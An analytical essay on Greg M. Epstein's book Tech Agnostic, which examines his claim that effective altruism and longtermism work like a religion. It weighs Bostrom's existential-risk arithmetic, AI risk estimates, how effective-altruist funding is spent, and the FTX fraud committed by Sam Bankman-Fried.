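# Greg M. Epstein's critique of effective altruism and longtermism in Tech Agnostic

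## What does Tech Agnostic argue, and what are effective altruism and longtermism?

In *Tech Agnostic* (2024), Greg M. Epstein argues that Silicon Valley's technology culture has become the world's most powerful religion. He counts effective altruism and longtermism among its beliefs. Effective altruism is a movement and research project that uses evidence and reasoning to find out how to help others the most. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority.

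Epstein is the humanist chaplain at Harvard and at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), serving students without a religion, and he wrote the bestseller *Good Without God*. From 2013 he led the Humanist Hub, a congregation of atheists and agnostics that met more than a thousand times before he and his colleagues closed it in 2018. According to MIT's profile, *Greg Epstein*, a decisive factor in the closure was his conclusion that technology was already a kind of congregation for many of the secular young people he hoped to serve.

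### Tech as a religion

In the book's introduction, Epstein distinguishes "Tech" from technology. Technology in general is as old as stone tools and midwifery, and he does not object to it. Tech is a recent offshoot, a set of companies, products and convictions that developed alongside personal computing. Its adherents hope to connect all people to one another and make every fact knowable, and they trust that engineers will one day build machines that surpass their makers. Epstein considers himself a heavy user and opened his phone 532 times in one week of writing.

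Epstein does not present the comparison of technology with religion as new. Neil Postman made it in *Technopoly* (1992), and the historian David Noble's *The Religion of Technology* (1997) traced the wish for technical progress to religious hopes of perfection. Epstein focuses more narrowly on Tech and adds the claim that it is now more powerful than any traditional faith.

Much of Epstein's argument depends on his working definition of religion as "the combination of institutions, cultures, identities, rituals, values, and beliefs" through which people bind themselves together and find meaning. It doesn't mention a god, and Epstein regards the supernatural as optional for many believers. He also says he deliberately uses the word in its Western, Christian-centred sense, because Christianity established itself as the model by which people classify everything similar. The two statements are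 a little inconsistent, because the definition is broad enough to include Zen or a football club, while heaven, hell and the apocalypse, which he later looks for in Tech, belong to a much smaller family of faiths.

Epstein recognizes that his broad definition of religion includes a lot. He allows that the University of Texas football team might qualify, and would class it among the "minor to middling cults". He thinks Tech differs in its reach, with billions of devices, trillions of dollars, and customers who use the products almost every minute of the day. Tech therefore meets his definition fairly easily. The harder and more interesting claim is that nothing else has such a hold on daily life.

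In the introduction, Epstein asks himself whether he means literally or metaphorically that tech is a religion, and answers "Yes". He means both. He grants that the comparison is imperfect but says that no better concept is available for what technology does to the world. Some real cases support the literal reading. *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, an article adapted from the book, describes Anthony Levandowski, a former Google engineer who registered a church for the worship of an AI godhead. Epstein also interviewed Lincoln Cannon, a Mormon theologian who believes that the resurrection of the dead is the same event as the "singularity", the moment when people merge with superior machines. But these groups are small, and most smartphone owners have joined nothing like them, so for them the case has to rest on whether the comparison is useful. Epstein defended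 it on that ground in a 2024 interview, the Center for Humane Technology's *Greg Epstein on the "Tech-God Complex"*, saying that people have real tools for being sceptical of a religion and that calling Tech a religion helps more than calling it a culture or an industry.

In the same interview he explained the two terms that organise his account of belief. A theology is a tradition's grand narrative, and doctrines are its members' specific beliefs, such as that there is a heaven or a triune God. He chose the hockey-stick graph, whose line runs flat and then shoots upwards, and the invisible hand of the market as Tech's equivalents of the crucifix. The invisible hand invites an objection that many of his interviewees raised, that the real religion is capitalism. Epstein told the Center for Humane Technology that tech "ate capitalism" and that no other form of capitalism is left. In the book's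 introduction he also gives a historical answer, that technology is much older than capitalism. That answer doesn't meet the objection, because Tech, the thing he calls a religion, is on his own account much younger.

The book moves from beliefs to practices and then to reform. Epstein gives theology and doctrine a chapter each, follows them with chapters on hierarchy, ritual and apocalypse, and ends with the apostates, heretics and humanists from whom he hopes for a reformation. He recommends that readers become tech agnostics. In an interview on the Super Data Science Podcast, *Tech is Our New Religion And It Needs Reformation* (2024), he said that a tech agnostic sees technology as a tool, not as the purpose of human life, and takes some pride in admitting what nobody yet knows about its effects. He also said that effective altruism comes up in the early chapters on belief. The introduction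 mentions it in one sentence, about the danger of an AI catastrophe.

### Effective altruism in its own terms

*Effective altruism in depth*, the introduction on the movement's website, describes effective altruism in more neutral terms, as a research field joined to a practical movement. Researchers look for the most pressing problems and the best remedies, and supporters act on the findings with their money or their careers. The movement is founded on the observation that some charities help 100 or even 1,000 times as many people as others do with the same resources, so a donor who compares charities first can achieve far more than one who gives to whichever charity asks.

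The movement took shape in Oxford, where two young groups wanted a common legal parent so that they could employ staff: Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to effective charities, and 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation named after the hours in a working life. In December 2011 seventeen people voted on a name for the parent body and chose the Centre for Effective Altruism. The name then spread to the whole movement. The philosopher William MacAskill, one of the founders, has since tried to define the term in *The Definition of Effective Altruism*. He says that he is not trying to describe a fundamental aspect of morality, and compares the distinction to that between science, which seeks general truths, and engineering. On that view, people with different moral theories can share the project of effective altruism.

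Supporters of effective altruism look for problems that are large, tractable and neglected. They also try to be impartial, giving no less priority to helping others merely because they are far away or even of another species. Malaria is the standard example. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, estimates that insecticide-treated bednets save a child's life for about $5,500 on average, whereas governments in rich countries will typically spend over $1 million to save one. Factory farming is an example of a neglected problem. Americans give about $5 billion a year to pet shelters and $97 million to advocacy against factory farms, although about 1,400 times as many animals pass through factory farms as through shelters. The movement's introduction gives similar prominence to preventing pandemics and to AI alignment, the problem of ensuring that AI systems continue to further human values as they match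 or surpass human abilities.

Effective altruism's best-known career advice is earning to give. The 80,000 Hours page *Earning to give* defines this as taking a better-paid job than one otherwise would, provided the job is harmless or useful in itself, and donating a large part of the extra income, typically 20 to 50 per cent of one's salary, to highly effective organisations. The page gives the example of Jeff Kaufman, a software engineer at Google. On a salary of $250,000, he could give away $125,000, nearly enough to pay two charity directors $65,000 each. Kaufman left Google in 2022 to work directly on the early detection of pandemics. 80,000 Hours does not recommend earning to give as the best path for most people. The page traces the idea to John Wesley, the founder of Methodism, who told his followers to gain, save and give all they could. It also once presented Sam Bankman-Fried,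 the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, as a model.

Effective altruism has shifted its focus towards AI. 80,000 Hours has ranked the risks of AI as the most pressing problem since 2016. In *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), it said that companies might plausibly build AGI (artificial general intelligence that matches people across most tasks) by 2030. It would therefore put its active effort into helping that transition go well and do little or no new research on careers in unrelated causes. Not everyone in effective altruism made the same shift, and the movement still supports bednets. But people it inspired also helped to start alignment teams at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, so it has direct ties to the industry Epstein writes about.

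### Longtermism and the size of the future

An AI that escaped human control would affect every later generation as well as this one, so both effective altruists and longtermists have reason to try to prevent it. A person can accept effective altruism without longtermism, since giving bednets to children alive today requires no view about the distant future.

Future people matter. If someone carelessly buries poison and it injures a child in two hundred years, the injury is as real as it would be tomorrow. Longtermists need only hold that strangers in the distant future matter a good deal, not that they matter as much to a parent as her own children do.

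If humanity lasts a million years, about as long as a typical mammalian species, and its population stays at its present size, about eighty trillion people are yet to be born, or ten thousand for each person alive today.

People alive today can affect how future lives go and whether they happen at all. This is the most contestable step. Present actions, such as emitting carbon, plainly have distant effects, but somebody choosing between two actions has to know which has the better ones. Extinction is the clearest case, because nothing later can reverse it.

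Together these steps support the modest conclusion that the long-term future is one important priority among others. Strong longtermism is the view that it is the main priority, and that claim depends on the quantities involved. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) gives the best-known calculation. He defines an existential risk as one that threatens either the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable development. Under the second half of this definition, it would be an existential catastrophe if humanity survived in comfort but never came near the limits of feasible technology. Bostrom suggests that permanently ruling out any transformation of human biology might count too.

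For his most cautious estimate he leaves out space travel and digital minds. He supposes that the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can sustain a billion people at a time. With a life of about a century, the arithmetic is:

10⁹ people × 10⁹ years ÷ 100 years per life = 10¹⁶ lives

Now suppose that some action lowers the risk of existential catastrophe by one millionth of one percentage point. A percentage point is 10⁻² and a millionth of it is 10⁻⁸, so the expected gain, the size of the benefit multiplied by its probability, is:

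10¹⁶ lives × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives

That is a hundred million lives. Bostrom describes it as at least a hundred times the value of a million lives. Saving that many people with bednets would cost $550 billion at GiveWell's figure of $5,500 a life.

Bostrom then repeats the exercise for a future of digital minds, with 10⁵² lives of ordinary length. He gives that figure a 1 per cent chance of being right and supposes that the risk falls by only a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point. He writes that this reduction is worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives, or 10²⁰ lives, but his own inputs give 10³⁰. The error is a factor of ten billion, yet it makes no difference to the argument, which suggests how completely the size of the future dominates it.

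The sum also depends on moral premises, which Bostrom states: lives usually have positive value, two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and it makes no difference when a life occurs or whether the person already exists. Someone who thinks it is good to make existing people happier, but neutral to create new happy people, will not count most of the 10¹⁶ lives.

A reader who accepts those premises must also believe that humanity has a long future. Bostrom reports that estimates of 10 to 20 per cent for the total existential risk this century are fairly typical. If the risk stayed at 10 per cent in every later century, humanity could expect to last about ten more centuries. At a billion lives per century, that makes 10¹⁰ lives, and the same tiny reduction in this century's risk would be worth about a hundred lives instead of a hundred million. The figure of a hundred million therefore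 also assumes that the risk soon falls to a very low level and stays there. The philosopher David Thorstad begins *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, a series on how such estimates become inflated, with Bostrom's calculation.

The other factor, the reduction in risk, is even harder to check. Bostrom concedes that the usual risk estimates rest heavily on subjective judgement, and the difference between an estimate of 10 per cent and one of 20 per cent is ten million times the reduction in his example. No record or experiment could show a donor that her gift had lowered the risk by 10⁻⁸, or that it had not raised the risk by the same amount, which would mean an expected loss of a hundred million lives. Bostrom replies to such doubts that a risk can be hard to quantify without being negligible: a cave is unsafe to enter if you cannot tell whether a hungry lion is inside.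 That is a good reason for caution, but it does not show how much a particular precaution reduces the risk, and the calculation requires that number.

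## Why does Epstein call effective altruism and longtermism religious?

Epstein once asked the leaders of Harvard's effective altruism group, in his office, what they believed. He said on the Super Data Science podcast that at most one of them held a traditional religious belief, and the others were atheists, agnostics and the like. He still came to see their movement as a modern faith. Its members, he said, trust data as an exact guide to how to live and donate.

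Epstein's criticism depends heavily on the word "exactly". In the same interview, he said that humanists like himself rely on reason and evidence together with compassion, so he can hardly object to using evidence. Effective altruists do put numbers on choices that most people leave to feeling. In its list of the world's most pressing problems, 80,000 Hours estimates that an extra person working on one of them can do 100 to 1,000 times as much good as one working on, say, education in rich countries. But the organisation also writes that it is "pretty sure" the order of the list is wrong in some ways, and it points readers to other people's lists, including the United Nations' development goals.

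The data are also very uneven, with plenty on bednets and almost none on the end of the world. 80,000 Hours judges work by its expected value, so it is open to backing work that may have no effect. On AI, then, effective altruists act on guesses where the data run out. Epstein could call that faith with better reason, though it is hardly faith in data.

### Heaven and hell

Epstein sees the future that longtermists hope for as a kind of heaven. In an interview with Justin Hendrix, *Salvation, Abundance, Apocalypse* (2024), he described it as trillions of digital beings living in the cloud, powered by distant stars. He credits the vision to Bostrom, and he told Super Data Science that many people believe effective altruism was ultimately aiming for it. Bostrom's figure of 10⁵² digital lives is far larger than "trillions". This future resembles heaven because it is a glorious and very distant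 world that gives present effort its purpose.

Epstein moves between the effective altruists and Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who predicts that people will merge with machines, as though they shared one hope. But Kurzweil hopes to live in the future he predicts, much as a Christian hopes to go to heaven. By Epstein's account, Kurzweil takes about 200 pills a day to live long enough to upload himself. A longtermist donor doesn't expect to be around in a million years to benefit from their donations.

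In the book's introduction, Epstein classes the risk that AI will kill everyone as "Tech Hell". But hell punishes unbelief, and extinction would kill people whether they had donated to prevent it or dismissed the risk. Epstein gives a closer match in the article adapted from the book, where he retells Roko's Basilisk, a thought experiment from LessWrong, an internet forum about rationality. It imagines a future superintelligence that forever tortures anyone who failed to help create it, even those who merely heard the story and ignored it. However, the thought experiment is a poor guide to what effective altruists think, and LessWrong's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, banned discussion of it.

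Epstein cares most about how ideas of heaven and hell influence people. He told Hendrix that people are afraid to bet their lives that such claims are false, so they support theologies they might otherwise criticise. He argued that someone who hears that humanity stands on a precipice, and that only the speaker can lead it away, has a strong reason to follow. He was alluding to *The Precipice*, a book about existential risk by Toby Ord, a philosopher in the effective altruism movement.

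Speaking to the Center for Humane Technology, Epstein also compared appeals for investment in AI to the prosperity gospel, whose preachers tell followers they will get rich by handing over their savings. Aza Raskin, one of the hosts, added that an infinite future benefit could justify any amount of harm along the way, and Epstein agreed. Bostrom's arithmetic gives that worry some support. If an undetectably small reduction in risk is worth more than a hundred million lives, someone who trusts the calculation and accepts no other moral limits could excuse a great deal of harm.

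The prosperity gospel fits the companies that build AI better than it fits the people who warn against it. Epstein's example is Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who was seeking as much as $7 trillion for data centres. According to Benjamin Hilton of 80,000 Hours, in *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, about $50 million went to reducing the worst risks from AI in 2020, while billions went to making AI more capable. Epstein partly answers this in the book's introduction, where he writes that the tech religion depends on two promises at once, that it alone can save us because it alone can destroy us. That describes a company that raises money by warning about its own product, but not a campaigner who wants the product delayed.

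### Cyborgs and flesh-and-blood relationships

Epstein's moral complaint is that this distant future draws attention from the present. He told Hendrix that the longtermist attitude is to forget about climate, racism and gender oppression and get to the stars. He told the Center for Humane Technology about data centres that use perhaps 20 per cent of the water in one small area near Mexico City, where farmers are running short of water for their crops and animals. He said in *Episode 569* of the unSILOed Podcast that effective altruists had for years ranked unaligned AI above climate change, nuclear war and authoritarianism, and called this as bizarre as any theological tenet he had come across.

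Danielle Citron, a University of Virginia law professor who studies how people hurt others from behind screens, gave Epstein a more personal version of the complaint. She suggested that people who make it their goal to build a society for future cyborgs, such as Elon Musk and Sam Bankman-Fried, have no real flesh-and-blood relationships of the kind Martin Buber described. Buber, an early twentieth-century Jewish existentialist philosopher, held that people can meet one another as whole persons and not merely as objects to use or study. Epstein recounted Citron's remark to Hendrix and said it appears on page 86 of the book.

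This is speculation as a claim about the private lives of Musk and Bankman-Fried, but it is stronger as a criticism of the method. Bostrom's calculation adds lives up as units, and nobody can have a relationship with one of 10¹⁶ possible people. But a donor in Boston will never meet the child in Malawi who sleeps under the bednet she paid for, either. If Buber's standard ruled out concern for people one cannot meet, it would rule out most foreign aid and nearly all climate policy, which Epstein wants more of. The standard works better as a warning about what happens to people who think of others only as units.

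### The 10 per cent risk

In the book's introduction, Epstein writes that effective altruists and the tech billionaires who fund them put the chance that AI will kill everybody in the next hundred years at "no less than" 10 per cent. His note cites the 80,000 Hours list of pressing problems, as updated in May 2023. The 2026 version of the list gives no percentage, but in the organisation's longer profile of the problem, Hilton puts the risk of an existential catastrophe caused by AI in the next 100 years at "around 10%". He uses "existential" to mean extinction or an equally permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. He calls the figure very uncertain and reports that some experts put the risk as low as 0.5 per cent and others much higher than 50 per cent. The *Public explainer on AI as an existential risk* quotes an older and even looser 80,000 Hours estimate of something like 10 per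 cent for "a severe, even existential catastrophe".

Epstein therefore treats a central guess as a minimum, and he describes a category that includes people surviving without power as the death of everyone. He also attributes to a whole movement an estimate that Hilton presents as mainly his own view, though his colleagues broadly agreed.

In *The Precipice*, Ord also puts the risk of existential catastrophe from AI at one in ten, and the total risk from all causes at one in six. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes his warning not to treat the numbers as completely objective or precise, since they are meant to show only the right order of magnitude. Ord adds that a sceptic who put the AI risk at one in a hundred should still regard it as a key global priority.

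Epstein's slip doesn't make the fear he describes any less serious, because few people would be comforted by the difference between extinction and permanent disempowerment. It does affect his comparison, because preachers don't usually say that hell has a 10 per cent chance of existing and that they are open to a figure of 0.5 per cent.

### Bostrom and the charge of murder

Epstein told Publishers Weekly that Bostrom expects trillions of digital beings in the future, but only if people immediately do everything they can to bring them into being, and that if we don't, "we are essentially murdering them". In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), his best-known paper on the subject, Bostrom does argue that each year without advanced technology and space colonisation leaves a vast number of worthwhile lives unlived, and he describes the loss as an opportunity cost.

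His conclusion, however, is that utilitarians should maximise the safety of technological development and not its pace. The reason is easy to see with the figures from his later paper, in which the Earth stays habitable for another billion years. A delay of one year then loses a billionth of the future. An extra percentage point of extinction risk loses a hundredth of it:

10⁹ years × 1/100 = 10⁷ years

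On these assumptions, removing one percentage point of risk would be worth a wait of up to ten million years. Epstein told Super Data Science that humanity should learn to treat people better on Earth before it projects anything into space, and that moving slowly might have real benefits. He and Bostrom have different reasons for avoiding haste, but their views on it are closer than Epstein's paraphrase suggests.

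The language of murder comes from the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whom Epstein quoted to the Center for Humane Technology. Andreessen believes that slowing AI will cause deaths, and that deaths AI could have prevented are "a form of murder". He means living people who die for lack of a cure. Epstein's paraphrase has some basis, since a utilitarian who counts only total welfare sees a serious loss when a happy person never exists. But that loss is not murder, because murder requires a victim and Bostrom's argument is about people who do not exist yet.

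### Where the money goes

If effective altruists had given up on the present, their spending should show it. Lucas Moore of Giving What We Can made a rough estimate of that spending for 2025 in *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026*. The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, which gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. So Epstein is right that tech billionaires pay for much of the movement.

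| Share of 2025 money | Global health | Global catastrophic risks | Animal welfare | Climate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All organisations (about $2 billion) | 50% | 30% | 10% | 5% |
| Coefficient Giving (about $1 billion) | 35% | 50% | 10% | not listed |
| GiveWell (about $490 million) | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| All the others (about $490 million) | 40% | 20% | 10% | 20% |

About $1 billion therefore went to the health of poor people alive today, and about $600 million to catastrophic risks, which include pandemics as well as AI. Several funders, some of them active in AI, did not report, so the true share for AI may be higher. The share for catastrophic risks has risen from about 20 per cent in 2024, but funding for global health is growing too. Coefficient Giving has raised its 2026 commitment to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion. GiveWell reported in *Scaling Our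 Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) that it had already committed over $400 million by the middle of the year, nearly as much as in all of 2025.

Epstein's criticism is stronger on the particular causes he names. Climate gets about a twentieth of the money, and Moore has no category for racism or gender oppression. Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* found that the priority surveyed effective altruists gave to climate change had fallen to its lowest level by 2024, while the priority they gave to AI and animal welfare had risen steadily. Advice has shifted more than funding, as 80,000 Hours' turn towards AI shows.

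The staff of 80,000 Hours defend the low rank of climate change by pointing to what others already spend. By their estimate, preventing engineered pandemics gets $1–2 billion a year, a five-hundredth of what climate change gets, so they expect an extra person to achieve more by working on pandemics. This is a judgement about where help is scarce, and someone who makes it can still think climate change is terrible. The staff also write that they don't want even all of their own readers to work on the top problems, whereas Epstein suggested on the unSILOed Podcast that they tell every young person to work on AI. They think that AI and pandemics would plausibly still come first for somebody who cared only about people alive today, if powerful AI could arrive by 2030.

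### Does the likeness count against the beliefs?

Daniel Barcay, Raskin's co-host at the Center for Humane Technology, pointed out to Epstein that even if technologists' beliefs resemble religion in every way he describes, "it doesn't mean that they're wrong". Barcay feared that religious language would let technologists escape responsibility because they might be right about the power of what they were building. If people think of AI as a god whose arrival they can only await, they will pay less attention to designing it well.

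Epstein allowed that technology might turn out to be powerful enough to justify everything, but asked how much wishful thinking lay behind the idea. In the article adapted from his book, he argued that people evolved religious patterns of thought to cope with anxiety about death and the future, and that computing culture recycles them. If he is right, the popularity of belief in digital immortality is weak evidence that it is possible, because people would want to believe in it either way. Wishful thinking is a less natural explanation for the belief that AI may kill everyone, though fear can also distort judgement.

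The motive does not show whether the belief is true in either case. Climate activists also warn of catastrophe, ask for sacrifice and gather in large crowds, but one has to check the temperature records to know whether they are right. A resemblance to religion is only a reason to check a prediction more carefully, especially when the person making it also wants people's money. Epstein often asks only for that extra care. He told Hendrix that he was only an agnostic about the tech religion and did not know which of its prophecies would come true.

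Epstein sometimes goes further. He told Barcay and Raskin that there was not enough evidence that AI would transform everything, and that much of the talk about it belonged to myth or religion. Barcay replied that a grand claim is not necessarily a distorted one, and asked whether the real danger was that the technologists might succeed. Epstein turned to the environment and the neglect of present problems, which are fair concerns but did not answer the question. After Epstein left, Raskin complained that the conversation had been "a little too dismissive of the raw capabilities" of the technology, and Barcay agreed.

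Epstein told Hendrix that Kurzweil always places the singularity ten or twenty years away and "never next month", because next month somebody could measure his progress. But some predictions at the time had dates near enough to test. Jon Krohn, the host of Super Data Science, told Epstein in December 2024 that Altman expected artificial general intelligence in 2025 and Kurzweil expected it before 2029. Altman's date has passed, and 80,000 Hours was still writing in 2026 that such AI might arrive within a decade.

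Researchers have also measured AI's progress, so believing in it doesn't require faith. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, tracks the length of tasks that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. That length was about an hour in March 2025. METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that public models had reached up to 27 hours by November 2026, on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In the same month, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's AI, Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. He released the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified it as correct in *Lean verification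 of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

These results bear on only part of the case for AI risk. Ord started from the view, which he took from experts, that there was roughly a one in two chance of AI agents able to outperform people at almost every task within the century. If a catastrophe requires such agents, his total of one in ten implies a chance of about one in five that they would bring one about:

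1/2 (such agents exist) × 1/5 (they cause an existential catastrophe) = 1/10

Progress since 2024 raises the first number. If such agents were almost certain to exist and nothing else changed, the total would double to one in five. But a proof in number theory is very weak evidence about the second number, which depends on whether people can keep control of systems more capable than themselves. Waiting can't test it either, since another decade without a catastrophe would be consistent with a risk of 1 per cent or of 20 per cent. Kurzweil's uploaded minds and Bostrom's 10⁵² digital lives are just as untested. Epstein's agnosticism is much easier to defend on these questions than on what the machines can do.

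## What does Epstein make of Sam Bankman-Fried and the collapse of FTX?

Nobody can yet check most of the predictions Epstein doubts, but court records document the career of Sam Bankman-Fried, effective altruism's most successful recruit. In 2012, when Bankman-Fried was an undergraduate at MIT, William MacAskill had lunch with him and advised him to earn to give. Bankman-Fried went into cryptocurrency, founding a trading firm, Alameda Research, and then FTX, an exchange that held customers' money while they bought and sold digital coins. FTX became the second-largest cryptocurrency exchange in the world.

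Peter Beck (2026) reports in *Sam Bankman-Fried and the Lies We Tell Ourselves*, a book review for Lawfare, that FTX's charitable Future Fund gave $160 million in 2022 to organisations aligned with effective altruism. About $33 million of that went to groups connected with MacAskill, who also helped lead the fund. The philosopher Alice Crary (2023) lists commitments of $14 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism, $15 million to Longview Philanthropy, which MacAskill advised, and roughly $7 million in fellowships, prizes and the like. These add up to slightly more than Beck's $33 million, perhaps because the fund never paid some of the money it committed.

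In November 2022 a leaked balance sheet revealed how far FTX's finances depended on Alameda. Customers rushed to withdraw their money, but FTX could not pay them because Bankman-Fried had moved billions of dollars from their accounts to Alameda. He had spent customers' money on property, political contributions and investments, including $500 million for a stake in the AI company Anthropic. A jury convicted him of fraud and conspiracy in 2023. The next year Judge Lewis Kaplan found that he had repeatedly committed perjury at his trial and sentenced him to 25 years in prison. Customers had lost about $8 billion, investors $1.7 billion and lenders $1.3 billion, as Larry Neumeister (2026) of the Associated Press reported in *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction*.

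The appeals court rejected Bankman-Fried's appeal on 12 June 2026, the same week he applied for a presidential pardon (ABC News, *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case*, 2026). He had argued that the trial judge should have let him show that his investments were sound and that investors would eventually be repaid. The appeal judges answered that he defrauded customers as soon as he moved their money, "regardless of how strongly he believed he might later return the money" (ABC News, *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal denied by federal court*, 2026). In September he asked the Supreme Court to review the conviction and an $11 billion forfeiture order (Law360, *Bankman-Fried Asks Justices To Review His Fraud Conviction*).

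### Jesus, Paul and Constantine

Epstein discussed Bankman-Fried on the Super Data Science Podcast in December 2024. He said that effective altruism had gone through a major rebranding, and the host, Jon Krohn, supplied Bankman-Fried's name. Epstein then called Bankman-Fried the movement's prophet and "a Jesus figure". He asked Krohn to imagine a Jesus who was also the biggest funder of his own movement, with $27 billion that he had pledged mostly to Paul. In this comparison, Paul stood for MacAskill, and Toby Ord would also get some of the money.

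The comparison is a spoken remark that sounds improvised. In the book's introduction, Epstein doesn't name Bankman-Fried, referring only to the "many tech billionaires" who fund effective altruism. The article adapted from the book doesn't mention him either. The book does mention him elsewhere, in a remark by Danielle Citron about people who lack flesh-and-blood relationships.

Epstein is right that Bankman-Fried was both a hero and a source of money, though Beck more cautiously calls him one of the movement's largest donors, alongside Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. The Future Fund gave $160 million in 2022, less than 1 per cent of the $27 billion in Epstein's example. When FTX failed, Bankman-Fried had promised but not yet given most of the money effective altruists hoped to receive from him.

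The roles fit less well, because Paul spread a faith that had begun with Jesus, whereas MacAskill helped to found effective altruism and then recruited Bankman-Fried to it. A better model is the general Constantine, who appears in the opening pages of Epstein's book. Preparing for battle in 312, Constantine looks for a god who will give him an advantage over his rival, and his conversion helps to turn a minor cult into the religion of an empire. Bankman-Fried, too, was a powerful convert who made a young movement richer and more famous. The main dispute about him is how far he believed and how far he found the belief useful, and the same question arises about Constantine.

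### The castle and the book tour

Epstein told Krohn that the effective altruists had "absolutely bought a castle", which he believed was in Scotland and had cost $17 million. The building is Wytham Abbey, a manor house near Oxford. Effective Ventures, then the parent charity of the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours, bought it for about £15 million to host conferences and workshops. Epstein's price is roughly right, but he brought up the castle while describing what MacAskill and Ord would do with Bankman-Fried's fortune. The money came from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), and so mainly from Moskovitz and Tuna. Effective Ventures later put the house up for sale.

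Epstein also said that the movement had "reportedly" paid $10 million for MacAskill's latest book tour. He gave no source for the figure, which is best treated as unconfirmed. A manor house and an expensive publicity campaign have little to do with the fraud, though both would support a complaint about how effective altruists spend money on themselves, especially when they ask other people to compare every donation with buying bednets.

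### Did the ideas license the fraud?

The financial journalist David Z. Morris blames effective altruism itself. According to Beck, Morris argues in *Stealing the Future* (2025) that the movement gave Bankman-Fried the belief that the ends justify the means. Morris's draft chapter *"Earn to Give" and the Ethics of Mediocrity* starts with the philosopher Peter Singer's question of why people feel less obliged to save a dying child in a distant country than one drowning in front of them. Morris writes that effective altruists' focus on measurement led "inexorably" from Singer's example to earning to give.

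Even if it did, earning to give in a harmless job is very different from theft. A donor who steals to give must also believe that he may harm some people whenever this helps others more.

The trial produced evidence that Bankman-Fried did believe this. Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda and had been his girlfriend, testified that he called himself a utilitarian and thought that utilitarians could not justify rules such as "don't lie" and "don't steal". She had pleaded guilty and was cooperating with the prosecutors, which is a reason for some caution. She also recalled him saying that he would flip a coin that destroyed the world on tails, as long as heads made the world more than twice as good. Suppose that heads makes it 2.1 times as good. The expected value of one flip, with today's world counted as 1, is:

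1/2 × 2.1 + 1/2 × 0 = 1.05

Someone who cares only about expected value accepts the bet because its average gain is 5 per cent, and has the same reason to accept the next one. After ten flips, the expected value is 63 per cent higher, but the chance that anyone is still alive is 1 in 1,024.

Nick Bostrom's calculation also relies on expected value, but his rule of thumb in the same paper is to maximise the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe. Anyone who followed that rule would refuse to flip the coin. Ellison's testimony is therefore stronger evidence against unlimited gambling on expected value than against concern for the distant future.

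Some effective altruists want to make that separation explicit. *Sam Harris and William MacAskill on SBF and EA*, a post on the movement's forum, warns against a set of beliefs that Ryan Carey called "risky beneficentrism". Beneficentrism is the view that helping others should be a central purpose in life, and "risky" refers to the danger of pursuing that purpose recklessly. The post urges effective altruists to reject these beliefs publicly and to dissociate themselves from leaders who still hold them. This concedes something to Morris, because it implies that some members of the movement hold these beliefs.

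Beck thinks Morris explains part of Bankman-Fried's conduct but does not show that effective altruism was the dominant influence. Morris himself describes him as an addictive gambler, and a gambler may take wild risks with other people's money without any philosophy. Beck also compares Bankman-Fried with Elizabeth Holmes, who went to prison over her health company, Theranos. She was not an effective altruist, but she too believed that faking success for a while would lead to a breakthrough that benefited the world.

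Beck thinks the best evidence in Morris's favour is the 20-minute speech Bankman-Fried made at his sentencing, in which he defended his actions instead of pleading for mercy. But in that speech he repeated his defence that FTX would have survived if nobody had leaked the balance sheet. By saying that his customers would have got their money back, he was denying that he did them much harm, not arguing that the harm was worth it for the sake of future generations.

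Bankman-Fried's statements are also a poor guide to his beliefs. In January 2026, while seeking a pardon from President Trump, he had an intermediary post a thread on why he had become a Republican in 2022. Beck suspects that effective altruism may have been a similarly convenient facade. Ellison's account weakens that suspicion a little, because she described what he said in private, where he had less reason to pretend.

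Even if Morris is right about the motive, longtermists would have the same reasons to think that future people matter and that there may be trillions of them, just as a priest's crimes don't change the arguments about God. Longtermism alone would not be to blame for earning to give, because the same advice raises money for bednets. A critic could still object to longtermism as a practical guide if it made believers more likely to excuse serious harm. Showing that would require comparing many believers with similar people who had never heard of it, and FTX is one case. Holmes committed fraud without effective altruism, and Jeff Kaufman earned to give at Google and defrauded no one.

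### A donor the movement needed

Epstein's comparison suggests a simpler failing, that effective altruists revered a man whose money they needed. There is good evidence for this. 80,000 Hours held Bankman-Fried up as a model. MacAskill promoted him as a figure in effective altruism, and particularly in longtermism, according to *What We Owe to the Future, William MacAskill*, a scholarly review of MacAskill's book. Time magazine reported in March 2023 that people who had worked with Bankman-Fried at Alameda began in 2018 to warn the movement's leaders about his conduct.

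This can explain why people trusted Bankman-Fried, but not why he stole. The trust doesn't require a religious explanation either, since Tom Brady and Larry David endorsed FTX, and investors with every reason to inspect its accounts lost $1.7 billion. The review of MacAskill's book describes "epistemic hubris", or excessive confidence in one's own knowledge, as common to many recent venture capital scandals.

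Unlike the investors, who might lose their own money if they failed to ask questions, effective altruist charities might lose a gift if they asked them. MacAskill helped to lead a fund whose grants went partly to organisations he was connected with, so he had an ordinary conflict of interest of the kind that universities and museums also face. Epstein told Krohn that tech agnostics want to flatten Silicon Valley's hierarchies, and FTX is a good example of why, whether or not one calls the hierarchy a priesthood.

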